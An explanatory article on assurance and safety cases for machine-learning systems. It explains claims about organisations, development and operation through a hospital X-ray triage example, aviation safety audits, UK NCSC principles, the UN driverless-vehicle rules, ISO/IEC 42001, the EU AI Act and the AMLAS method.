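# Assurance cases for machine-learning systems: claims about organisations, development and operation

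## What is an assurance case, and why would it make claims about an organisation?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated context. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. A company or public body writes one to convince others, typically a regulator or customer, that a system that could do harm is acceptable for a particular use. Nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have had such cases for decades. Cases for systems with machine-learned parts came later, but by 2021 Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, saw industry and academia settling on assurance cases as the way to argue that these systems are safe.

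Test results and engineering analyses make up part of a typical assurance case. The rest is statements about people and institutions, such as that the staff are qualified or that a manager has the authority to stop the machine.

Such statements are older than machine learning. Safety cases have their longest history in nuclear licensing. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) describes the British regime under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, where a plant needs a licence to operate and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. The offshore oil industry followed after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018). Under the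 regulations of 1992, an operator had to show that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety, as well as measures against major accidents, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator.

### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a record of something that somebody observed or did, such as a test report or a maintenance log. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the top claim, usually through several layers of sub-claims. Context specifies what a claim is about, such as the software version, the users and the place. All the sub-claims that an author offers in support of one higher claim form its claim set.

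A side-claim justifies a step in the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example from software testing. Three sub-claims support the claim that the testing was sound: the means of judging the results was sound, the test procedure was sound, and the software on the test bench was the real software. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could have spoiled the tests. This condition is the side-claim, and it needs its own evidence, much as a list of hazards does. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to end up deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above them.

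Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort its chest X-rays so that radiologists look first at the images most likely to show something urgent. The main danger is that the model puts an urgent image, such as one of a collapsed lung, at the bottom of the queue. A small assurance case, with invented figures, might run as follows.

- Top claim: using version 3.1 of the model to order the chest X-ray queue is acceptably safe in this hospital.
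  - Context: adult patients, one radiology department. "Acceptably safe" means that patients with a collapsed lung wait no longer on average than they did when radiologists read images in order of arrival.
  - Assumption: a radiologist reads every image on the day it arrives.
  - Argument: go through the ways in which the model could delay an urgent reading, and show that the hospital has dealt with each.
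    - Claim 1: the model places at least 95 of every 100 images of a collapsed lung in the urgent group. Evidence: results on 400 such images from the hospital's own archive.
    - Claim 2: the developer's training images came from every type of scanner that the hospital uses. Evidence: the developer's data records.
    - Claim 3: staff compare the model's ranking with the radiologists' reports every week, and go back to order of arrival if missed cases pass a set limit. Evidence: the log of weekly comparisons.
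    - Claim 4: the hospital has a named safety officer with the authority and the working hours to suspend the model. Evidence: the officer's job description and the duty roster.
    - Side-claim: claims 1 to 4 deal with every credible way in which the model could delay an urgent reading. Evidence: a hazard analysis.

Engineers commonly draw such trees in one of two notations. The British firm Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence and describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. In this notation, claims branch downwards into sub-claims and end in evidence, and an optional argument node explains how the lower items support the claim above. The Goal Structuring Notation draws claims as rectangles ("goals"), reasoning steps as parallelograms ("strategies") and evidence as circles ("solutions"), with solid arrowheads for support and hollow ones for context. Its reference text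 is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. A diagram in either notation records its author's claims but does not by itself prove them, as SCSC states explicitly.

### Four kinds of claim

Claim 1 in the hospital's tree is a system claim, about what the model does, in this case its success rate on one kind of image. Claim 2 is a development claim, about how developers made the model. Development claims cover requirements, data, training and verification. Claim 3 is an operational claim, about the model in use, including how staff integrate, monitor, change and eventually retire it. Claim 4 is an organisational claim, about the hospital and what it has equipped its people to do.

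Claims 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the hospital replaces the model with a rival product. Claim 4 could remain almost unchanged, but someone would have to establish claim 3 again, with new comparisons and probably a new limit.

The accepted idea of an assurance case already allows claims about organisations. The definition in the Goal Structuring Notation standard covers "a system, service or organisation", and Adelard's sample claims include "Design personnel are suitably qualified" alongside one about the safety of a system during shutdown. The definition does not settle whether a fact about an organisation is good support for a claim about a system. SCSC is cautious about such support. It classes evidence about process as "indirect" when the claim concerns a product, and notes that readers often find indirect arguments unconvincing in isolation.

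The top claim also depends on who makes the case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) distinguishes three parties. A supplier's top claim concerns the properties of a component, a manufacturer argues that a whole system is safe for its intended use, and an operating company has to argue that its own actual use is safe. The hospital is an operating company, and it cannot establish its top claim by forwarding the developer's test report, because the report contains nothing about the hospital's queue, staff or patients. The standards body ISO (2025) addresses its specification on assurance cases for health software to healthcare organisations as well as developers.

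### Why machine learning pushes the argument beyond the finished system

A reviewer of conventional software can often check a requirement against the code that implements it. This is not possible with a model that learns to recognise collapsed lungs, because nobody wrote down what a collapsed lung looks like in terms of pixels. Instead, the developer supplied labelled images and an algorithm adjusted the model until its outputs matched the labels. Explaining the model's behaviour therefore largely means explaining which images the developer used, who labelled them and how the developer checked the result. Claims about the images, labelling and checks are development claims, and they depend on organisational claims about the competence of the people involved.

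Adler and Klaes, of the Fraunhofer institute IESE in Germany, show how this causes problems for existing standards. Functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 assign each safety function a "safety integrity level" and provide tables of the measures developers should take against software faults at each level. The tables were designed for ordinary programming, and training a neural network involves such different steps that the tables give little guidance.

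New tables would not be enough, because the target at the strictest level is one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. The comparison is rough, because the standards apply those targets to random hardware faults and set no number for software, and the model figures date from 2022 and vary by task. But if a gap of roughly that size remains, most of the safety has to come from what surrounds the model, as it does in the hospital, where radiologists read every image anyway.

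Testing only partly fills the gap. A test set is a small sample of the images that the model will process, and the number of error-free tests needed to support a very low error rate soon becomes impractical. Dong and colleagues stress that reliability also depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. The chance of an error on a random input is the sum of the error rates for each kind of input, each weighted by that kind's share of the total. Suppose a model misses 2% of urgent cases on images from fixed scanners and 20% on images from portable bedside machines. In a hospital where one urgent image in ten comes from a portable machine, it misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% of urgent cases. Where half of them do, the same model misses 11%. A claim about the model's error rate therefore includes an unstated claim about the hospital's mix of images,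 and somebody at the hospital has to know that mix and notice when it shifts.

There will be some inputs that nobody has thought of at all. Adler and Klaes give the example of mobile robots in an open work yard. If the engineers never considered a certain type of moving object, a robot may make the wrong evasive manoeuvre when it meets one, even though every function performs exactly as specified.

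After a system is deployed, the developer may issue version 3.2, the hospital may buy a new scanner, or a respiratory epidemic may change what the typical chest image looks like. In *TIGARS*, a project on autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) hold that a case must address both whether a system is trustworthy enough to deploy and whether it will stay so as its environment changes, threats evolve and parts fail. Past tests cannot establish the second point, which needs a claim that certain people will keep monitoring the system and act on what they see. *TIGARS* accordingly recommends a British specification on security for safety-related systems that covers policy, organisation and culture as well as technical design. A more recent proposal, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), would have the top claim name the model version, the tasks and the operating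 conditions. It would also have the case list the changes that call for restriction or fresh validation, though such a list is useful only if somebody has the job of checking it.

These are differences of degree, since ordinary software also gets updates and no one tests it exhaustively either. But machine learning removes much of the other support that a case for ordinary software can rely on where tests fall short, namely the specification and the readable code.

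### Where an organisational claim can stand in the tree

One organisational claim about the hospital is that the radiology department employs enough qualified radiologists. An author can use it as a sub-claim, an assumption, or a reason to trust a piece of evidence, and that choice determines what a critic can challenge.

As a sub-claim, the staffing claim stands beside claims 1 to 4 and needs evidence, such as rosters and professional registrations. A critic can attack it with a defeater, a specific reason for doubt. Three months of rosters full of unfilled shifts would be a rebutting defeater, because they would show that the claim is false. The critic can also accept the claim but argue that it is irrelevant. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) gives two tests for this. In the part of a case that deals with risk, every claim should concern the system or its elements, and every item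 should have a direct role in the causal chain that leads to harm. Staffing passes the causal test, since a misplaced image hurts the patient only if nobody reads it in time. It passes the other test only if the hospital defines the "system" as the whole reading service, including its people. A certificate for the developer's quality management would fail the causal test, so under the guidance it would belong in a separate argument about confidence.

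In the tree above, the claim appears less conspicuously, as the assumption that a radiologist reads every image on the day it arrives. An assumption in the Goal Structuring Notation is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that applies to the whole argument beneath the point where the author attaches it. The author doesn't have to give evidence for it. A critic may still call it false and, if right, undermine everything below it, but the case contains no roster to audit, so the critic has to find one. This makes it tempting to present a weak organisational claim as an assumption, and a sensible reviewer will check the assumptions early. SCSC warns against the similar mistake of labelling information as context when it actually supports a claim. By the same reasoning, a hospital that relies on same-day reading to keep patients safe ought to argue that it happens.

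The remaining option attaches the claim about the organisation to the evidence. Claim 1 rests on results from 400 archive images, and those results are meaningful only if qualified people decided which images show a collapsed lung. SCSC treats staff competence as essential backing for evidence that people produce by hand. The notation lets an author mark a link or an item of evidence with a small black square that points to a separate argument for trusting it.

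How much can hang on such backing is easiest to see with a measure of evidential weight that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim. Write P(e | c) for the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) for its probability if the claim is false. The weight is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Imagine that a good model would pass the hospital's test nine times in ten. If radiologists labelled the images independently, a bad model might pass one time in ten, and the weight is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. If they were short of time and mostly agreed with the ranking that the model had already put on the screen, a bad model might pass six times in ten, and the weight falls to 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. The test report would look the same either way. (Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting actual numbers on these probabilities, and prefer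 rough grades such as low, medium and high.)

A critic who shows that the labelling was hurried has an undercutting defeater, which removes the reason for thinking the model is good but leaves open whether it is. The weakness of this position is that critics may never discover such problems, because authors need not supply a confidence argument for every item and may put the argument in a separate document. The facts can also be hard to recover. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, found that companies mostly collected their security evidence team by team, with no framework across the organisation, and that the difficulties in managing it were mainly organisational.

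One fact can also occupy all three positions. If the department is badly short of radiologists, a staffing sub-claim is false, the same-day assumption fails, and the labels behind claim 1 become doubtful, although the three look unrelated in the written case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without asking what the items have in common. With organisational claims, the items often depend on the same few overworked people.

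## How are claims about an organisation broken down?

The hospital supported claim 4, that its safety officer can suspend the X-ray model, with a job description and a duty roster. Both documents could be accurate even if the officer never looks at the weekly figures, or the head of radiology overrules every attempt to suspend the model. The claim combines three others that need different evidence: that the procedure exists, that people follow it, and that it works.

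### On paper, in use and in effect

Companies that design and build aircraft run safety management systems. FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Part 21 Type and Production Certificate Holders* (2024), a circular from the US aviation regulator, describes these systems as an organisation-wide, preventive approach to safety. Such a system combines a safety policy, the promotion of a safety culture, formal methods for finding hazards and reducing risk, and checks on overall safety performance.

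The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades each element of these systems at four levels. *Status update on SMS implementation* (Bosso, Grama and Boersma, 2024) presents the levels and EASA's audit form. For example, confidential error reporting is "present" if there is a reporting channel with a database and defined responsibilities, and "suitable" if staff can easily reach and use it. It is "operating" if people do use it, trained investigators look for root causes and the person who reported the error is told the outcome. It is "effective" if staff express confidence in the channel and their reports influence management decisions. Roughly, "present" and "suitable" correspond to a procedure that exists, "operating" to one that people follow, and "effective" to one that works.

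An auditor can quickly establish that a procedure exists by reading documents. To find out whether people follow it, the auditor needs records from a period of normal work, as well as interviews, because records contain only what somebody chose to write down. Evidence that the procedure works has to come from outcomes, such as a release that somebody stopped or a planted fault that staff found, and these can take years to accumulate.

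EASA's figures from 2024 illustrate the difference. Of the 337 aircraft design organisations under its oversight, 49 had every element of the system present, 15 had every element suitable, 4 had every element operating and 1 had every element effective. EASA had no grades for roughly 120 others, and the organisations still had until March 2025 to comply, so timing partly explains the low totals. But the drop from level to level is what one would expect if procedures are easier to write than to put into practice.

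EASA also set its threshold for compliance below the top of the scale. Every element had to be present and suitable, and a minimum set had to be operating, but none had to be "effective". Only 14 organisations met this threshold. For the safety policy, the audit form accepted a review that the organisation had scheduled but not yet carried out. This is reasonable for a new scheme, but a finding of compliance supported only the claim that procedures existed and people had begun to follow them, not the claim that the procedures worked.

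Even accurate records can mislead, because auditors check only a sample of them. If developers skipped a required review on one release in ten, an auditor who checks ten releases at random has a 35% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.9¹⁰). Checking thirty releases cuts the chance to about 4%. Neither figure applies if the company picks the releases.

In *Assurance by Principle*, a report on British product security based partly on more than 30 expert interviews, Spencer (2023) warns that arguments that depend on users following the correct procedure can also feed a blame culture. Spencer advises fitting the argument to how people actually work, not turning its assumptions into rules for them. If the hospital's radiologists often finish the day's images the next morning, the hospital should rewrite its assumption about same-day reading before disciplining them.

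Some of the three claims can also hold without the others in a less familiar way. A five-person team may handle incidents very well with no written procedure. Its record is then real evidence about those five people, but weak evidence about the company once two of them leave.

Here, a procedure "works" if it does what it is meant to do, for instance if reports of problems lead to changes. This does not establish that the product is safer, a problem that a US pilot scheme encountered when it appraised software companies instead of their individual products.

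### The recurring groups

Organisational claims in aviation audits, security schemes and vehicle rules cover largely the same topics. The table sorts them into seven groups. Many entries adapt EASA's audit criteria or British security guidance, and the rest are illustrative examples.

| Group | It exists (documents) | People follow it (records, interviews) | It works (outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
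| Responsibility and acceptance of risk | A written rule names who may accept each level of risk | Signed decisions show that those people, and nobody else, accepted the risks | The responsible person has stopped or delayed something when the evidence was weak |
| Competence and staffing | Each safety role has set qualifications and hours | Training records and rosters match the people who did the work | Staff find faults that an examiner has planted |
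| Risk management | A procedure covers how staff find and rate hazards | The hazard log has recent entries from several departments | Few incidents have causes that were missing from the log |
| Suppliers and tools | An inventory lists every outside component and tool | Staff tested each one before first use and after each update | Staff caught faulty components before release |
| Security of the development environment | Rules define who may change code, data and models | Access logs match the rules, and leavers' accounts are closed | Hired attackers fail to get in, or staff notice them quickly |
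| Incidents and dissent | There is a confidential channel with deadlines for a reply | Staff use it and get replies | Reports lead to changes, and people who objected suffer no penalty |
| Culture | Management has published a policy on honest mistakes | Managers apply the policy in actual cases | Staff trust the policy |

In the group of claims about responsibility, the person who manages safety is usually not the person authorised to accept the remaining risk. EASA wants a safety manager with a direct line to the "accountable manager", the executive who answers for the whole organisation. Otherwise a project leader could overrule the safety manager without anyone senior hearing of it. Outcome evidence is hard to interpret. An officer who has not suspended the X-ray model in two years may have had no reason to, or may have been afraid to. The hospital would learn more from a drill in which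 the officer has to suspend the model on a normal working day than from another two years without a suspension.

An auditor can test risk management more directly by counting how many of the past year's incidents had a cause that was already in the hazard log. If 17 out of 20 did, the staff are good at foreseeing trouble, though they may be bad at other things. If only 3 did, the log has little practical value. EASA's form states that "hazard identification will never be complete", and for a first approval EASA asks only for a reasonable initial list.

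The middle claim is unusually easy to support for security of the development environment. Computers log every access and change automatically, so an auditor doesn't need to rely on anyone's memory. Showing that the security works is much harder, because a careful intruder may leave no trace in the logs.

A count of incident reports is also ambiguous, because few reports may mean either few problems or frightened staff. EASA's auditors therefore ask for the ratio of anonymous to open reports, on the reasonable assumption that people who trust the system sign their names. A claim that staff can dissent needs separate evidence, because a channel that handles routine reports well, such as those about a broken sensor, may never receive reports that are risky to make, such as an engineer's objection that the chief executive's launch date is unsafe.

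A written policy is weakest as evidence for claims about culture. Aviation regulators speak of a "just culture", in which an organisation does not blame people for errors that are in keeping with their experience and training. Almost any company can write such a policy, but EASA's top grade requires that people trust it and that staff representatives helped to decide where acceptable behaviour ends. Auditors usually have to talk to staff to find this out, preferably staff whom the managers did not select.

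### How a principle becomes a set of claims

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a method for turning broad statements about good practice into claims that somebody can check. The method grew out of disappointment with certificates. Spencer describes how evaluations under the international Common Criteria scheme became known as slow and expensive, and how vulnerabilities were later found in certified products. A lighter British scheme followed in 2011 and soon raised worries about box-ticking. The NCSC announced its replacement, principles-based assurance, in 2021. Evaluators now start from a principle, which describes an ideal state, and write a report that links evidence to claims and explains how confident they are. Previously, they compared a product with a detailed specification and issued a pass or a fail.

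An "Assurance Principles and Claims" document takes the place of the standard. One example is NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), for testing whether a connected product can withstand attacks from the internet. Its authors broke each principle down using the claims-argument-evidence method until they reached claims that a vendor can "simply and objectively" evidence. Principle 1.1 is "Follow an established secure development framework", and it becomes six claims:

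1. The framework is documented.
2. Developers have training in the framework and the tools.
3. The vendor maintains and updates the tools.
4. The vendor has identified the items that need configuration control, and uses version control.
5. The vendor captures and records requirements.
6. The software's design serves the needs of its users.

A vendor might support these claims with the framework document, training certificates, update logs, the version-control system itself, a requirements database and user research notes. The NCSC accepts document inspection, interviews and audits of test results. Vendors may assess themselves or use an NCSC-approved independent test facility. If a vendor cannot fully support a claim, the assessor works out what this means for the principle and usually records it as a risk. According to the NCSC, a vendor with good evidence for all the claims can say "in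 good faith" that it meets the principle.

The six claims are easy to check, which was the aim, but an assessor has to supply side-claims before they fully support the principle. The principle has the vendor follow an established framework, yet no claim covers whether developers follow the framework on real projects, though version control and recorded requirements are signs that they follow parts of it. The claims also don't require the framework to be an established one, so a vendor could document a home-made framework and train everyone in it. Nor do they cover whether using the framework leads to fewer vulnerabilities. Principle 1.3, on testing, comes closer to an outcome with the claim that the vendor deals with the defects that its tests reveal.

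The document contains 18 principles in five themes. Themes 1 to 4 cover secure design and development, the security of the build environment, deployment and maintenance, and communication with customers. The NCSC took these themes, with their 14 principles and 45 claims, unchanged from its document for the UK's code of practice on software security. Most of these claims are about the vendor's general practices. Theme 5 adds 4 principles and 25 claims about the individual product, for instance that it returns to a known safe state after a reset or checks its own firmware when loading.

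This division saves work. Once an approved facility has assessed a vendor on themes 1 to 4, the vendor doesn't need to submit that evidence again for its next product. It only has to state that the earlier evidence is relevant to the new product and produce new evidence for theme 5.

That statement of relevance is a side-claim, and it can matter a great deal. Suppose a vendor's London office earned the assessment with a door camera, and a company the vendor bought last year now builds a baby monitor in another country with its own build servers. The evidence about training and access control may hold for the camera team but not the monitor team. Some claims in the reusable themes are also effectively about the product. Principle 1.4 includes the claim that the software has no default passwords, and inspecting the camera cannot establish that for the monitor. An assessor who accepts reused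 evidence should therefore ask which people, tools and servers the two products share.

Compared with the seven groups, the claims in themes 1 to 4 cover suppliers, tools, the build environment and vulnerability handling well. They don't cover who may accept a risk, staff who object, or culture. The scheme also leaves out how well the product does its intended job, so a chest X-ray model could satisfy all 70 claims and still miss half the collapsed lungs.

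### Claims about a team that builds machine-learning models

For machine learning, the NCSC has published principles but no matching set of claims. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) came out of an exercise in which specialists attacked a generic machine-learning workflow on paper. The NCSC states that the principles are neither a checklist nor a comprehensive assurance framework. They follow the life cycle through requirements and development, deployment, operation and end of life. An earlier chapter, "Development prerequisites and wider considerations", is for an organisation that has decided to build a system but has not yet started. It covers how bad a failure would be, how much security risk the organisation will tolerate, and whether it has people with the right skills.

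The first principle in that chapter is "Enable your developers". The NCSC's two goals for it are that practitioners should be familiar with the weaknesses and failure modes of machine learning, and that team members at all levels should understand that security is a key part of the project. The NCSC does not assume this knowledge, because studies have found many practitioners unaware of the vulnerabilities in their algorithms, and data science courses often leave security out.

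The illustrative breakdown below, which is not the NCSC's, applies the claims method to the company that built the hospital's X-ray model.

- Principle, as a claim: the company's developers know the security threats to the X-ray model and are able to act on them.
  - Claim 1: a document lists the attacks and failure modes that matter for this model, and a named engineer keeps it current. Evidence: the document and its revision history.
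  - Claim 2: everyone who can change the training data, the code or the model has had training on that list in the past year. Evidence: training records, compared with the accounts that have access.
  - Claim 3: these people can recognise the threats in their own work. Evidence: interviews, and an exercise in which a colleague slips mislabelled images into a copy of the training set.
  - Claim 4: every release has had a security review, and a named person is accountable for it. Evidence: review records for a random sample of releases.
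  - Claim 5: the reviews change what the company releases. Evidence: fixes and delays that trace back to a reviewer's finding.
  - Claim 6: the managers who set deadlines understand the threats well enough to weigh them. Evidence: interviews, and minutes of meetings where security and a deadline were in conflict.
  - Side-claim: developers who know the threats, and whose reviewers and managers behave as described, have what they need to act. Evidence: reviews of past incidents, showing what got in the way.

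Claim 1 concerns whether a procedure exists, claims 2 and 4 whether people follow one, and claims 3 and 5 whether it works. A company that stopped after claim 2 would have a list and some attendance records, and many training programmes stop at about that point. The comparison with access accounts in claim 2 is meant to catch contractors and people who build models with automated tools. The NCSC is particularly concerned about the second group because they may not think of themselves as developers.

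Claim 3 has the best evidence, but the exercise tests only for attacks that the examiner has thought of. The NCSC describes this kind of attack research as immature, with new techniques appearing regularly, so a good result from last year loses value faster than a good result in a fire drill. The side-claim is the most likely to fail, because developers may know every threat on the list but have no time to act on it, a staffing problem that none of the six claims covers.

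The NCSC's later edition, *Machine learning principles*, no longer has a separate chapter on prerequisites. The nearest equivalent is principle 1.1, "Raise awareness of ML threats and risks", under "Secure design". The advice is similar and still applies to the whole life cycle, but the earlier layout made it clearer that some claims are about the company and not the model. Even so, the earlier prerequisites chapter also included "Design for security", which concerns both the organisation and the system because it includes working out how anyone would notice a jump in the model's error rate.

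### What the UN rules require of a car manufacturer

Cyber security assessments are mostly voluntary, but organisational claims are part of the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the steering, braking and signalling themselves. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. According to the UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers' main duties are to have an audited safety management system for the driving system's full life cycle, demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting on its performance in service.

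The rules come as two parallel texts because countries control vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country then decides through its own procedures what to adopt into national law.

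Neither text took effect everywhere immediately. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure for Regulation 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It was therefore not in force in early December 2026 and can enter into force at the end of January 2027.

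The drafters deliberately put a lot of weight on the manufacturer. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The performance requirements are qualitative. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that under the January draft of the global text the driving system "shall not cause a collision", but the draft sets no numerical limits. The EU had already taken this approach in its rules for fully automated vehicles. Their preamble, on EUR-Lex, gives the complexity of driving systems as the reason for adding a manufacturer's documentation and safety management system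 to performance tests.

What the manufacturer has to show about itself begins with a written safety policy. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance on paragraph 8.1.5.1 of Regulation 185, under which the approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, verifies that the policy covers five things:

- the principles and objectives of the safety management system;
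- a general recognition of the risks that come with automated driving throughout the life cycle;
- the organisation's structure and how it governs safety;
- evidence of management's commitment to safety;
- the ways in which the company engages its people in a culture of safety.

Under proposed wording that GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, the accountable executive's approval of the policy helps to demonstrate the commitment, and the governance has to suit the organisation's needs. On competence, the guidance concentrates on the qualifications and experience of people whose decisions affect safety. This focus is sensible because even an excellent perception engineer offers little protection if the person who approves the launch cannot understand the engineer's objections.

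Checking that a policy covers five topics shows only that the policy exists. Other parts of the rules go further. Sidley describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external, of a management system that covers development, production and the period after deployment. Authorities may also call for demonstrations or additional tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a proposed revision of the guidance separates safety performance indicators, which would track the driving system on the road, from key performance indicators, which would track whether the management system stays effective. An auditor could use these to assess the safety of the car and the working of the organisation separately. For example, a company might have a good year on the road because the weather was mild, while its backlog of uninvestigated incidents doubled.

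The most concrete demands concern incident handling. The drafts listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include guidance proposed by SAE, an engineers' association, on collisions that involve the driving system during testing. The manufacturer would analyse the root causes of each collision. If the driving system contributed to a collision, the manufacturer would have to give evidence, before approval, of how it had dealt with the causes in the final version. The guidance explains the rules and adds no obligations, but this passage would tie a claim about the company's investigations to a change in a particular system.

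After deployment the link would be looser. In May 2026 the European Commission and its research centre proposed that manufacturers analyse every safety occurrence but need not take corrective action in every case. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the proposal, a manufacturer could close an occurrence without making all the fixes it had identified, after weighing the consequences and the effect of making a change. There is a good argument for this, since a hurried software change can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. But "the manufacturer closed 98% of occurrences" would then show that people followed the procedure, and would give little evidence that anything got safer. An auditor would have to read the manufacturer's reasons for deciding against the remaining fixes.

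### What a management certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI in general. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It requires them to have an AI policy, defined responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and regular management reviews. An annex lists controls for matters such as data, suppliers and the reporting of concerns. The organisation chooses the controls it needs and justifies what it includes and leaves out in a "statement of applicability". It also decides which part of its business the management system covers. A certification body can then audit the management system and issue a certificate.

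A hospital that receives such a certificate from the developer of its X-ray model should first check the scope, which may cover a different product line, and then ask for the statement of applicability. If both are satisfactory, the hospital knows only that an auditor judged the management system to conform to the standard, based on a sample of records that may not have included version 3.1. The certificate contains no figure for missed collapsed lungs and no limit beyond which the developer would have had to withhold the model. The developer can also release version 3.2 under the same certificate.

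Article 17 of the EU's AI Act is law, and it applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes many systems for recruitment and many in medical devices. The provider has to run a quality management system with written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects. They include design control, testing before, during and after development, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents, resources and an accountability framework for managers and staff. Compared with ISO/IEC 42001, the list is closer to the product, since several of its items refer to duties that the Act imposes for each system. It has no separate item for culture or for staff who dissent. (The safety frameworks that developers of the most capable AI models write for themselves are a different kind of document again.)

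Under the Act of 2024, the requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses on its own list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone who relies on Article 17 should check the amended text.

For most of the uses on the Act's list, the provider checks its own quality management system under Article 17 and declares that it conforms, so there is no outside certificate. For some biometric systems, an independent "notified body" assesses the quality management system and separately examines and certifies the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Under the Act, approving the provider's management therefore does not replace examining the system, and even the second certificate covers only the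 system as the provider documented it.

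## How are claims about the development of a machine-learning system broken down?

The NCSC's claims about secure development describe a vendor's general practice, so the same evidence can serve several products. Other development claims concern a single model: what its makers required of it, which data they used, how they trained it and who checked the result. Researchers at the University of York have broken such claims down in detail in a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages. Each stage has activities, the documents or data ("artefacts") they produce, and a template for the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises the method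 and illustrates it with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

The table covers the first five stages. The sixth concerns deployment.

| Stage | Claim | Activity | Main artefacts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the wider system assigns to it | Engineers work out how the component could contribute to a hazard | Assigned requirements; descriptions of the system and its surroundings | The later stages, plus an assumption that the assigned requirements are right |
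| Safety requirements | The requirements for the model preserve the intent of the assigned ones | Engineers translate the assigned requirements into measurable ones | Requirements for performance and robustness | Expert reviews or simulations |
| Data management | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | The team specifies, collects and checks data | Data requirements; three separate data sets; a log of how the team made them | A justification of the data requirements; results of the checks |
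| Model learning | The development of the model was sufficient | Developers train candidate models, test them and choose one | The model; a development log | Internal test results; the reasons in the log |
| Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs that its developers have not seen | Independent engineers test the model or prove properties of it | A verification log | Test results and proofs |

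Engineers build the argument while they develop the model, and return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

### From a hazard to a number

AMLAS starts with the hazards of the whole vehicle. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs on a typical 1,000 miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the detector can miss it in some frames as long as the car still has room to brake. The resulting requirements are that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

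Whether 95% is enough depends on how the misses cluster. If they were independent, the detector would miss five frames in a row about three times in ten million. But a branch that hides the sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. The AMLAS scoping argument contains an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers have identified the right requirements, and the support for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole car. Someone who reads only the detector's case therefore cannot tell whether 95% was the right figure.

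The engineers next rewrite the assigned requirements to suit a learned model. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend, such as recognising a pedestrian, and what a developer can specify and measure. Under AMLAS, the engineers always write two kinds of requirement. Performance requirements set scores for the outputs that matter to safety. Robustness requirements set how far the inputs may differ from the training data before the scores may drop. In the stop-sign example, the detector must reach a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90 and keep that score across set levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

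Mean average precision combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit. A detector that finds only 90% of the signs, but never reports a false one and draws perfect boxes, scores about 0.90. It would meet the new requirement but breach the original requirement to find 95% of the signs. The figures are only illustrative. Paterson and colleagues tell the developer to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, which the developer could not do for this threshold.

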